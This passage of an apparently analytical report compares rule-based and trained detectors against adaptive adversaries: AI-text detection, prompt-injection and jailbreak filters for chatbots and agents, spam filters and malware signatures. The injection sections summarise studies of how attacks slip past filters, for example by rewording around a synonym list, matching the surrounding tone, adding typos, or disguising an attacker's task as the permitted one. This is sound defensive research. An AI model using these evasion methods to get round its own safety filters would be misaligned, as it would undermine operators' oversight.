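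A larger store of replies produces more false matches. Suppose an unrelated human text has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given stored reply, and that matches are independent. With ten million replies, about 1% of human texts would be wrongly flagged. With a billion, about 63% would. The company would have to require closer matches as its store grew, and would then miss more texts that had been heavily reworded. The store also contains only one company's replies, so it can't be used to detect text from a rival's chatbot or from an open model that people run on their own computers.

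Matching by meaning also doesn't show who wrote a text first. If a student asks a chatbot to polish an essay, the company stores a reply that means almost the same as the student's draft. If the student then hands in the original draft instead, the detector is likely to flag it. In Zha and colleagues' data, a single paraphrase by GPT-4o was only 0.068 from the human original.

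## Filters for malicious prompts when attacks are reworded

Operators of chatbots and AI agents often screen prompts for jailbreaks and injections before the language model acts on them. An attacker can word the same request in many ways, so a filter needs a representation that changes little when only the wording changes. The representation must also change when the purpose changes, because many harmless prompts share most of their words with an attack. These two requirements conflict as much for unlearned filters as for trained ones.

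### What survives a rewording

The harmless question "What is the capital of France?" can be written with a typo, as "What is the capital of Crance?", or paraphrased, as "Which city is the French capital?"

A filter that stores the exact phrase "capital of France" matches only prompts that contain that phrase. Its author could add a pattern for a paraphrase, but would have to think of the paraphrase first.

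Typos and paraphrasing affect character fragments less. These fragments are overlapping three-character pieces of each word, counting the space on either side, so "France" gives six, including "ran" and "anc". The original question has 24 different fragments. The version with the typo keeps 22 and the paraphrase keeps 14, so a classifier that weights fragments still has much of its evidence. It would have very little if the paraphrase shared no words with the original.

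An embedding should place the original and the paraphrase close together. It would probably also place "Is Lyon the capital of France?" nearby, although that is a different question. For the same reason, a filter that uses embeddings to match prompts to stored attacks may flag a question about an attack.

A language model's hidden state can change a lot even when the model interprets the prompt correctly. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a prompt that misspelled "France" as "Crance". The typo turned the hidden state at the end of the prompt by 44 degrees, more than the average of 35 degrees between unrelated prompts. The model still replied that the user probably meant France and gave the answer as Paris.

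### Matching against stored attacks

A filter can tolerate rewording without any fitted weights if someone gives it a list of synonyms. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, added a detector that works this way to an open-source filter that otherwise relied on regular expressions. The detector stores 187 attack phrases and 15 groups of synonyms, and it aligns each new prompt with the phrases. An identical word adds 3 points, a synonym adds 2, and a mismatched or extra word subtracts 1.

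For example, suppose the stored phrase is "tell me the capital city" and the synonym list pairs "capital" with "main". The prompt "tell me please the main city" gets 3 points for each of the four identical words and 2 for the synonym, and loses 1 for the extra word "please". It scores 13 in total, while a perfect match scores 15. The table shows what the detector added on three public test sets.

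| Test set | Regular expressions | With synonym matching |
|---|---|---|
| deepset: attacks caught | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| deepset: harmless prompts flagged | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject: harmless prompts flagged | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject: attacks caught | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |

On deepset, where most attacks are paraphrases, synonym matching helped a lot but still missed three-quarters of them. It also quadrupled the false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. A filter that treats related words as equivalent can confuse, for example, a request to show the instructions for a chemistry demonstration with a request to reveal a chatbot's hidden instructions.

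The regular expressions alone caught 2% of attacks on one dataset and 98% on another, so their detection rate on a single dataset is a poor guide to how well they work elsewhere. On three further benchmarks with 8,276 attacks, they caught 63%. They averaged about 92% on attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% on injections that read like ordinary requests.

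Munirathinam also reworded 20 attacks with knowledge of the synonym list. The synonym detector caught 19 of the originals and none of the reworded versions. This is a small test of one component, but it shows that an adaptive adversary can defeat a detector with no fitted weights.

Another of Munirathinam's unlearned detectors failed even though no attacker had studied it. It looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a document, on the theory that an injected instruction has a different author from the rest. Together with the regular expressions, it caught all 30 attacks in a set of documents that Munirathinam had generated. On 50 new documents, in which the injections matched the tone of the surrounding text, the style detector alone caught none of the 30 attacks. Its threshold suited the conspicuous commands in the first set.

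Embedding search removes the need for a synonym list. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) compared it with keyword and pattern filtering on six small open models, using 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts. Up to 42% of the prompts got a harmful response with pattern filtering, depending on the model, and 25–30% still did with embedding search on the larger models.

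The best defence Jaiswal and colleagues tried was to have a second language model check each reply before the user received it. With this check, two of the six models gave no harmful responses, and Llama 3.2 1B gave them to about 9.5% of the prompts. The check has no weights fitted to labelled attacks, and it can catch a harmful reply however the attacker worded the prompt. However, Jaiswal and colleagues ranked the defences by harmful responses alone, so a defence that blocks many harmless requests could still rank well.

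### Five defences and a few examples

The most direct comparison of rules and training on the same attacks is now two years old. Peng and colleagues took six jailbreak strategies and gave each of five defences a few examples of every strategy, plus the generated variants. They then tested the defences on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions of those strategies that no defence had been built on. The defences were:

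1. Regular expressions written by a language model, which block a prompt if any one of them matches.
2. Logistic regression on embeddings of the prompts.
3. Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with further fine-tuning on the examples.
4. The same guard without further training, but with the five most similar stored attacks included in its instructions.
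5. A reminder of the chatbot's principles, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt.

With one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the share of successful attacks by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. The regular expressions cut successful attacks by a factor of more than 15 on the original strategies, but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. The fine-tuned guard also caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless requests, so indiscriminate blocking alone doesn't explain its better results.

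Training alone does not seem to explain this result, because logistic regression on embeddings also lost much of its effect on the altered attacks. The guard that only used stored examples lost less, although nobody had fitted its weights to the new attacks. The two more robust defences both use a language model that processes the whole prompt and had already learned to recognise harmful requests. Peng and colleagues did not isolate that factor, but it fits their results better than the number of newly fitted weights does.

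The fine-tuned guard also needed many distinct training examples. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it had the generated variants. The variants only halved the success rate of attacks against the regular expressions and the logistic regression. Without the variants, the fine-tuned guard and the regular expressions both did worse than the added reminder, which involves no training.

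Later systems automate the updating, some by storing new attacks and others by changing the guard itself. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches the web for new jailbreaks and stores any it failed to detect. In a test of this feedback, its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small commercial guard model that was updated six times, each time in response to a new kind of jailbreak or harmful request. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a guard against a program that generates new attacks, and the guard caught an average of 95% of unsafe prompts on nine benchmarks.

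These systems were tested on different data, so their results can't show whether storing or retraining works better. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such filters, concludes that classifiers generalise better than rules to new jailbreaks because they can capture more complex patterns. This matches the results for the fine-tuned guard but not those for logistic regression on embeddings.

### Seventy-five patterns against a linear classifier

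*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports a much larger gap between rule-based and trained filters. The trained filter is a linear classifier that weights fragments of three to five characters and was trained on 5,000 prompts. The comparison also includes Prompt Guard 2, a small language model that Meta trained to detect injections and jailbreaks. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the TPR.

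| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hand-written patterns | 99.2% | 14.1% |
| Linear classifier on character fragments | 88.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 88.7% | 44.4% |

Corll says all three results come from the same test set of 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts, but the figures for the patterns must come from a larger set, which Corll does not identify. A recall of 14.1% on 248 attacks means 35 correct alarms, so the precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. The reported precision of 99.2% requires at least 118 alarms.

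The classifier would probably still have the higher recall on a shared test, because the gap is so large. But Munirathinam's results varied so widely between test sets that the 14.1% is a poor guide to how rules do in general. The classifier also reached its recall with false alarms on 11% of the harmless prompts, far above the usual 1%.

This was also not a test of rewording, since the test set covers the same four languages and eight kinds of attack as the training data. Corll planned to use a set of paraphrased attacks but discarded the results after finding that the set contained plain requests for harmful content and no injections. Corll regards paraphrases that remove the familiar character fragments as an open problem for this kind of classifier.

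The study's more useful evidence is about training data. Corll paired attacks with harmless prompts of similar language, format, length and topic, so that the classifier could not use those features to tell them apart. In an earlier version, training only on paired data gave an F1 score of 0.837, compared with 0.788 for training only on unpaired data. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) Classifiers trained on poorly matched data tended to give weight to fragments of words like "secret" and "password", which also occur in many harmless prompts.

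Pairing left some misleading cues. On security documents that quote or discuss attacks, the classifier raised false alarms 52% of the time at its normal threshold, compared with 21% for Prompt Guard 2. Character fragments can reveal that a text contains an attack phrase, but not whether the writer is using the phrase or explaining it.

### From no misses to 85 in 100

An appendix to *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) reports the clearest failure of a trained filter on altered attacks. Before fine-tuning, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 59% of the attacks in an existing dataset. After fine-tuning on that dataset, it missed none and raised no false alarms. The researchers then changed the content of the attacks but kept the structure of the task, and the fine-tuned model missed 85 out of 100.

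This is strong evidence that a perfect score on familiar attacks can be nearly worthless for predicting performance on altered ones. The researchers give no result for the original model on the altered attacks, and it might have missed 85 of them too, so the evidence doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model worse.

Wang, Zhang and Gu propose a filter that compares tasks instead of wording. A language model summarises in a few words the job the operator has given the chatbot, then summarises each task in the incoming text and judges whether it is related to that job. If the chatbot's job is to manage email, an instruction to send out a password is unrelated, however the attacker phrases it. In this report's terms, the filter is a reference detector with a known-normal reference, and it has no weights fitted to labelled attacks.

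The table shows the share of attacks that PromptSleuth and two earlier filters missed. DataSentinel is a fine-tuned classifier, while PromptArmor and PromptSleuth give instructions to a general language model.

| Filter | DataSentinel's own benchmark | PromptSleuth's benchmark | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0% | 66.7% | 48.8% |
| PromptArmor | 3.7% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0.1% | 3.4% |

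The two filters without fitted weights held up far better than the trained one. PromptSleuth's near-perfect score on the middle benchmark deserves some caution because the same team designed both the filter and the test. AgentDojo is better evidence because other researchers built it, and PromptSleuth wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs there.

PromptSleuth's success depends heavily on the language model that compares the tasks. In a smaller test with 43 attacks, it missed none with GPT-4.1-mini but 44% with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Comparing tasks also fails when the attacker's task resembles the permitted one. For example, if the user wants to book the cheapest hotel and the attacker wants to book the most expensive one, the summaries of the two tasks are nearly the same.

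### What a few typing errors do to a probe

A prompt's wording can also change by accident, since users often make typing errors. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. They then added about three common errors to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or using the wrong punctuation mark. The test is two-sided because they altered both harmless and malicious prompts.

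The AUROC fell by only 0.55 points, from 0.9980 to 0.9925, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many attacks. This can happen if the affected attacks fall only slightly in the ranking. For example, if 12% of attacks drop from above all the harmless prompts to below 5% of them, the AUROC falls by just 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006, but the probe no longer flags any of those attacks at an FPR of 1%. A new threshold can't restore the old performance, because the 85.4% was already measured with the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on the misspelt prompts.

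The probe lost 12.5 points mainly because it read only the last token of the user's message, and several of the typos were near the end. A typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but about ten tokens later the effect had dropped below 15% of its original size. A small neural network reading the same token lost as much as the probe, while probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a point.

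Reading more tokens helped less when typos were frequent. With a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the last-token probe and about 4 for designs that focus on the most informative tokens.

David and colleagues also tried two fixes that keep the probe on a single token. In one, they added misspelt prompts to the training data. In the other, the probe read the end of a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens, much like the classification suffix described earlier. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

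| Probe | Clean prompts | Misspelt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained with misspelt prompts | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reading after a fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Both repaired probes are as fully trained as the original. The suffix works better than the extra training data because it moves the reading away from the errors without the developer having to predict them.

Typing errors were a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. In a leave-one-dataset-out test like Fomin's, the original probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5% even without typos, and the suffix raised it only to 81.5%. David and colleagues didn't test an unlearned detector, so their results can't show whether one would do better than a trained probe. Matching an exact phrase would fail if the phrase were misspelt, but asking a language model directly might work well, since the models they tested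 nearly always interpreted misspelt prompts correctly.

### When rules add something to a classifier

An operator doesn't have to choose between rules and a classifier. The simplest combination blocks a prompt if either one raises an alarm, which can only increase both the attacks caught and the false alarms. Whether it is worthwhile depends on which attacks the rules match. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

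| Filter | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 850 | 1,000 |
| Classifier, threshold slightly lower | 855 | 1,050 |
| Classifier plus rules for attacks it mostly catches | 855 | 1,050 |
| Classifier plus rules for attacks it mostly misses | 960 | 1,050 |
| Classifier plus broad rules | 900 | 3,000 |
| Classifier, threshold much lower | 930 | 3,000 |

Both narrow sets of rules match 140 attacks and add 50 false alarms. The classifier already catches 135 of the attacks matched by the first set, so that set is no better than lowering the threshold. It catches only 30 of those matched by the second, so that set adds 110. The broad rules catch more attacks than the classifier alone, but fewer than a lower threshold with the same number of false alarms. Rules are most useful for a specific attack that the classifier is known to miss, especially while the classifier's developer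 prepares new training data. If attackers reword that attack, the rules stop catching it but still add the 50 false alarms.

Munirathinam's complete filter includes a trained classifier as well as rules. It blocked all 20 short attacks that Munirathinam wrote to defeat the style detector. The classifier flagged all 20, so the other detectors added nothing in that test, though they blocked 14 with the classifier off. An attacker who targeted all the components at once might do considerably better, but Munirathinam has not yet tested this.

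A second stage can also review the classifier's alarms instead of adding to them. If a language model examines the 1,850 flagged prompts and dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 4% of the real attacks, the filter catches 816 attacks with only 100 false alarms. This kind of review suits security documents that quote attacks, where Corll's classifier did badly, and it is practical because the slower model reads fewer than 2% of all prompts. But it can't recover the 150 attacks that the classifier let through, so if rewording makes the classifier fail, the second stage also has to read the prompts that passed.

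## Spam filtering: checksums, rules and learned filters

Spammers have been trying to get past filters since the 1990s, so email has a long record of detectors facing an adaptive adversary. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) estimates that spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. By then, both unlearned and learned filters were in use. *The Game Goes On* (Thomas and Samosseiko, 2006) lists checksums, keyword rules and statistical analysis as textbook strategies.

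### Checksums of known spam

A checksum is a hash of a message. In a network such as Vipul's Razor, when a user reports spam, their software sends the message's checksum to a shared database. Other people's mail servers look up the checksum of each new message and block the message if its checksum is listed. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse counts how many copies of each message mail servers have seen, so it doesn't need reports. A message with thousands of copies is bulk mail, but it may be a newsletter that people asked for, so users have to list the bulk senders they want.

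Exact matching almost never confuses two different messages, but a spammer's software can easily evade it by adding a new random string to every copy. For example, if the database contains the checksum of "Claim your free prize today" and the next copy reads "Claim your free prize today xkqz", the new checksum is completely different and the server finds no match.

A fuzzy checksum ignores the parts of a message that are likely to vary. The I-Match algorithm keeps only the words that appear on a fixed list, removes repeats, sorts what is left and computes a checksum of the result. If the list includes "claim", "free", "prize" and "today" but not "your" or "xkqz", both copies reduce to "claim free prize today" and their checksums match. The spammer can respond by adding a real word that is on the list, such as "garden", which changes the checksum again.

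One remedy, which Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman credit to researchers at AOL, is to compute several different checksums for each message. For example, a filter could use ten versions of the word list, each missing a random 30% of the words, and treat two messages as copies if any of the ten checksums match. A single added word defeats this filter only if all ten versions include it, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With three added words, each version has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of omitting all of them, so the filter finds a match only 24% of the time. With five, it finds one about 2% of the time. Leaving more words out of each version would help, but would also make unrelated messages more likely to share a checksum.

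Kolcz, Chowdhury and Alspector (2004) developed a more robust version of I-Match that consistently outperformed the original on spam. They also found that the choice of vocabulary affects the quality and stability of the checksums, and that word-selection methods from text classification work well for choosing it. These methods often select words by how well they separate labelled classes, so even a checksum can depend on labels.

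### Weighted rules and word probabilities

SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, relies largely on rules that its developers write by hand. One is a regular expression that matches misspellings of "Viagra" such as "Viaggra". Each rule has a score, and the filter adds up the scores of the rules a message matches. By default, it classifies the message as spam if the total is at least 5. A message that matches rules worth 2.4, 1.9 and 1.1 scores 5.4 and is blocked. Without the feature that triggers the last rule, it would score 4.3 and get through.

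People wrote the rules, but the developers fitted many of the rules' scores to mail already labeled as spam or legitimate. A filter with fitted scores counts as a trained classifier in this report, even though each of its rules is unlearned.

In a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham proposed counting words instead of writing rules. Suppose "free" occurs 400 times in 1,000 spam messages and 50 times in 1,000 legitimate ones. Graham doubled the legitimate counts to reduce false alarms, so the probability that a message containing "free" is spam is

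0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

If "prize" occurs 200 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail, its probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 0.95. The filter combines the probabilities for "free" and "prize" using Bayes' theorem, under the assumptions that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that words occur independently within each class. The odds of spam are 4 to 1 given "free" and 20 to 1 given "prize", so the combined odds are 80 to 1. This is a probability of 0.99, which is above Graham's threshold of 0.9.

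This is also a trained classifier, but its weights are easy to update, because each newly labelled message only changes some counts.

### How long the rules lasted

Some spam cues last much longer than others. Fawcett tested which words were unusually frequent in each week of a 2002 spam archive. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred throughout the year, while "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged with the Nigerian money scam. Virus Bulletin's *Enhancing the efficiency of learning-based spam filters* (2007) describes how an important feature in a learned filter can become irrelevant within a few months.

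In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb published one of the first large studies of how long spam techniques last. They applied 495 SpamAssassin tests, each for a particular feature of spam, to about 1.4 million spam messages collected over three years. By the end, 236 of the features (48%) had disappeared or nearly disappeared, and 64 (13%) remained in steady use. The other 195 fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

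In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study with 169,274 messages and classified 51% of the features as extinct and 31% as persistent. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. These criteria count a feature as extinct even if it never appeared in the mail, which probably inflates the 51%.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The table shows how much the developers changed the rules between these releases.

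| Release | Rules | New rules | Rules dropped from the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | | |
| July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 (53%) |
| June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 (53%) |
| June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 (26%) |
| January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 (46%) |
| June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 (40%) |

For each release, Calais Guerra and colleagues counted how many of its new rules matched the average spam message. The number fell after the release date for every release except the one from 2009, which was too recent for spammers to have reacted. This measure ignores the rules' scores, so it is good evidence that hand-written patterns go out of date even when no fitted weights are involved. The researchers could not measure false alarms because they had no legitimate mail.

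The drop could be fast. For over 65% of spam from 2006, the January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release did, but that share was less than 30% for spam from 2007. Some of that change may be because the 2009 release matched more rules on the later spam, which its developers had seen.

A successful rule can also stop matching because spammers abandon the trick it detects. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail disguised ordinary letters as numerical codes, which legitimate mail rarely does. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spammers dropped this trick soon after filters began to detect it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. Another trick, splitting words with invisible formatting tags, has many variants that are hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

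Spammers seem slower to abandon features that are hard to change. Subject lines entirely in capitals, which are easy to change, fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin started checking for them. But Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten features that became more common after detection, and five of them concern the greeting that a sending computer gives to the mail server. Changing that greeting may require changes to the network of hijacked computers that sends the spam. However, the rules for two of those five features date only from 2009, so spammers had had little time to respond.

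Martins da Cruz and Cormack found a similar difference with a learned filter. On one person's mail, it did nearly as well with only the headers as with whole messages, but much worse with only the body. They suggest that spammers change what they write more than how they send it. How long a cue stays useful may therefore depend more on how hard it is for spammers to change than on whether a person or an algorithm chose it.

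Deleting old rules can also make a filter miss spam it used to catch. One group of messages, about 11% of the total and mostly from before 2002, got past nearly every release. The 2007 release caught a third of them, but the 2009 release caught almost none. The lender's white-car rule had the opposite effect, preserving knowledge that retraining would have lost.

### Adding innocent words

Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006) explain in *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques* that misspellings defeat keyword rules and legitimate-looking text confuses statistical filters. Padding can also defeat checksums. Fawcett noticed in 2003 that spammers were adding common English words and nonsense to messages to evade both word-probability filters and content hashing.

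Suppose the spammer adds two words to the message with odds of 80 to 1, and each word has a spam probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The combined odds fall to 80 / 16, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.83. The message is now below the threshold of Graham's filter, although it still contains "free" and "prize". Adding words with a probability of 0.5 would have no effect, so the spammer has to find words typical of legitimate mail.

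In a 2005 study, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how many such words a spammer needs to get past two learned filters. One used naive Bayes, the method behind Graham's filter, and the other used logistic regression. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer to each message got half of the blocked spam through. If the spammer could send test messages and see which were blocked, 30 words were enough. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe how real spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they found a way past the filter. Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail introducing them.

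A learned filter can try to anticipate these changes. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something. Their method works in two steps:

1. Calculate the cheapest set of changes that would get each spam message past the existing filter.
2. When a new message looks legitimate, check whether it could be a spam message with those changes, and raise its probability of being spam accordingly.

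In simulated attacks, this filter did much better than ordinary naive Bayes. But the method assumes that the spammer's costs are known and that the spammer is still trying to beat the old filter. A spammer who knew about the new filter could tailor messages to evade it.

These studies show that learned filters are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than hand-written rules, which neither study attacked.

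### Eight months of one person's mail

The best direct comparison is Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. They ran several filters on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, in the order they arrived. SpamAssassin combines hand-written rules with a learned word-probability filter based on Graham's idea, so they could test the two separately. The start and end figures are estimates from a trend fitted to the whole period.

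| SpamAssassin set-up | AUROC | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed, start | Spam missed, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.9920 | 0.19% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Word probabilities only, with corrections | 0.9985 | 0.17% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Both, with corrections | 0.9994 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Both, without corrections | 0.9900 | 0.07% | 16.1% | 2.7% |

The rules and the learned word-probability filter blocked almost the same share of legitimate mail. The rules missed more spam from the start, and they got worse while the learned filter improved. This contradicts the common claim, but the conditions favoured the learned filter. Nobody updated the rules, but the learned filter received the correct label after every message, even though real users don't correct every mistake immediately.

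The learned filter in the last row did not have that advantage. In this set-up, which is SpamAssassin's default, the word-probability filter learned from the hand-written rules' classifications, without any labels from the user. By the end, the combination missed 2.7% of spam, compared with 11.4% for the rules alone, so the learned part could adapt without human help. However, an early burst of virus emails inflated the starting figure of 16.1%, and over the whole period the combination ranked messages slightly worse than the rules did.

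The opposite test is to freeze the learned filter as well. Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on one month of mail and tested it on messages that arrived months later. On one person's mail, the AUROC was 0.9998 with recent training data and 0.998 to 0.999 with training data about six or seven months old. On another's, it fell from about 0.99985 to 0.99975 over about ten months, a change within the margin of error.

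All these figures are above the 0.9920 for SpamAssassin's rules. The mail and the filters were different, so this is only weak evidence that a learned filter beats rules when neither is updated. For the first person, though, the fall from 0.9998 to 0.998 means ten times as many wrongly ranked pairs. This may be why Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman say that filters trained on recent spam do much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old.

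### The filter or the upkeep?

Exact checksums failed soonest, since a spammer could defeat them by changing the next copy. Hand-written rules typically lost value over months or years. How long a learned filter lasted depended on how hard spammers were trying to beat it. Microsoft trained its first one on mail from 20 people and left it unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam until filters became common enough for spammers to avoid those words.

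The filters also differed in how quickly they could be updated. A checksum network can block a message as soon as people report it, but the new entry covers only that message and its close copies. The SpamAssassin releases in the table came 9 to 29 months apart, and Calais Guerra and colleagues left out most of the releases in between because the rules had barely changed. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message, and could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

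Resources partly explain that difference. Hotmail belonged to Microsoft, while SpamAssassin was an open-source project, and nobody has measured how well hand-written rules would have done with the same effort behind them. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that with regular updates, SpamAssassin's effectiveness did not change substantially over two years as spam evolved. SpamAssassin combines rules with a learned filter, so this result can't be credited to the rules alone.

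The method can't be fully separated from its upkeep, because the method determines how much work the upkeep takes. Retraining turns new labels into new weights automatically, but somebody has to think of each new rule. Martins da Cruz and Cormack's filter blocked more legitimate messages when they updated it only with new spam, so the labels have to cover legitimate mail as well. In the history of spam, the clearest advantage of learned filters is that they are easier to repair. There is much less evidence about which kind of filter lasts longer without repair.

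Large providers have had good reason to keep both matching and learned filters. If a spammer finds a message that gets past a learned filter, matching can stop the spammer from sending it unchanged to millions of people. The spammer then has to randomise the message without triggering the learned filter. Google said in 2019 that new neural networks in Gmail were working alongside its existing rules and learned filters. In 2023 it reported that Gmail's spam classifier caught more spam with fewer false alarms using a new text representation trained to tolerate misspellings and lookalike letters.

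## Antivirus and intrusion signatures against changing attacks

Antivirus scanners and network intrusion detectors compare files and traffic with stored patterns of known attacks, much as checksum networks do with email. These patterns, called signatures, are probably the best-known detectors without fitted weights. New ones must be added constantly because attackers keep changing their programs. Learned malware detectors also lose accuracy over time, and a few recent studies have tested signatures and learned detectors on the same malware.

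### Matching bytes

A byte signature is a sequence of bytes that occurs in known malware and is not expected to occur in legitimate software. YARA, the standard language for writing signatures as rules, lets an analyst list several patterns and a condition for combining them, such as "any two of these three". Unlike a hash of the whole file, a YARA rule still matches if the malware's author changes bytes outside those patterns.

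Malware authors responded by encoding their programs. Suppose the malicious code contains the byte values 12, 40 and 7. A packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts programs, might add 5 to every byte in one copy and 9 in the next. The first copy contains 17, 45 and 12, and the second contains 21, 49 and 16, so a signature for one misses the other. Each copy also carries a short decoder that restores the original code when the program runs. Scanners could search for the decoder, but malware authors learned to vary that too. Malware that re-encodes itself this way is called polymorphic. An early example, the virus 1260, appeared in 1990.

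Antivirus makers turned to emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, waits for it to decode itself and then searches the decoded, or unpacked, code. Singh and colleagues examined more than 3,500 unpacked samples from three malware families, spanning over five years. Pairs of consecutive instructions hardly changed, and retraining a classifier on newer samples barely improved its accuracy. The three families may not be typical, but the result suggests that much of the apparent drift in malware comes from packing. Packing scrambles a classifier's input as thoroughly as a signature's, so unpacking should help both.

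Signature authors also wrote more general patterns that skip the bytes where variants differ, and rules about behaviour. A behaviour rule might flag any program that encrypts hundreds of a user's documents within a minute, whatever its bytes are. Malware can evade such a rule by staying inactive while a scanner monitors it. General patterns can match legitimate files. In *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) found that one widely shared rule raised 1,337 false alarms in their tests because it matched a common way of writing data as text.

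### Attacks newer than the rules

Signatures can detect some zero-day attacks, meaning attacks that were unknown when the rules were written, although people often say they can't. *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) tested Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, on 356 severe attacks using an old official rule set. The rules should in theory have covered 173 of the attacks, while the other 183 were newer than the rules. Snort detected 54% of the known attacks on average and 17% of the newer ones.

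Some of those detections would be of little practical use. Holm checked how the rules had caught the newer attacks, how prone they were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, and conservatively estimated a detection rate of 8.2% for these attacks. So signatures catch some new attacks, but far fewer than known ones, even though they have no fitted weights. The low rate for known attacks also matters, because a detector can miss an attack it has a rule for.

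Current rules can also miss old attacks. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) replayed a 2011 recording of traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to the intrusion detector Suricata. With 50,010 active rules from May 2026, Suricata raised no alerts. The test used only one recording, and the paper presents a rival, learned detector. Its conclusion that a signature system needs prior knowledge of a threat is broadly right, though Holm's 17% shows that a rule written for one attack sometimes catches another.

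### Thirteen years of intrusion rules

In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied how about 130,000 rules aged in daily use at a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. The rules came from commercial suppliers and the company's own staff. The records cover 2008 to 2021, but those for the commercial rules start only in 2018 or later.

The staff's rules led to the most investigations per week when newest, and the rate fell within several weeks. This resembles the decline of new SpamAssassin rules but is weaker evidence of ageing, because the records don't include attacks that the rules missed. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that attacks changed, or that clients fixed the weaknesses the attacks relied on. In the second case, the rules would still work but have less to detect.

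About 85% of the rules never raised an alert, and 0.5% of the rules raised more than 80% of the alerts. The 85% figure is hard to interpret because the alert records end in mid-2018, before some rules could have been added, and because a rule that never raised an alert may be for a rare attack.

Developers changed the detection logic of only about 23% of the rules. In a sample of 50 changes to the staff's own rules, 36% made the rule narrower and 10% made it broader. Rules involved in at least one false alarm investigation received about three times as many changes to their detection logic as rules whose investigations had all found something real. Much of the upkeep therefore went into reducing false alarms, while new rules dealt with new attacks. Developers rarely deleted old rules, and one explained that an attacker might still use the old version of a tool.

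### Waiting for a signature

A signature can't be expected to catch an attack until someone has written and released the signature. Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011), in *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured this delay for new Snort rules released between November 2007 and August 2010. The median rule appeared 27 days after the software flaw it concerned entered a public database. Where code exploiting the flaw had been published, the median rule came 145.5 days after that code, and 96% of rules came after it.

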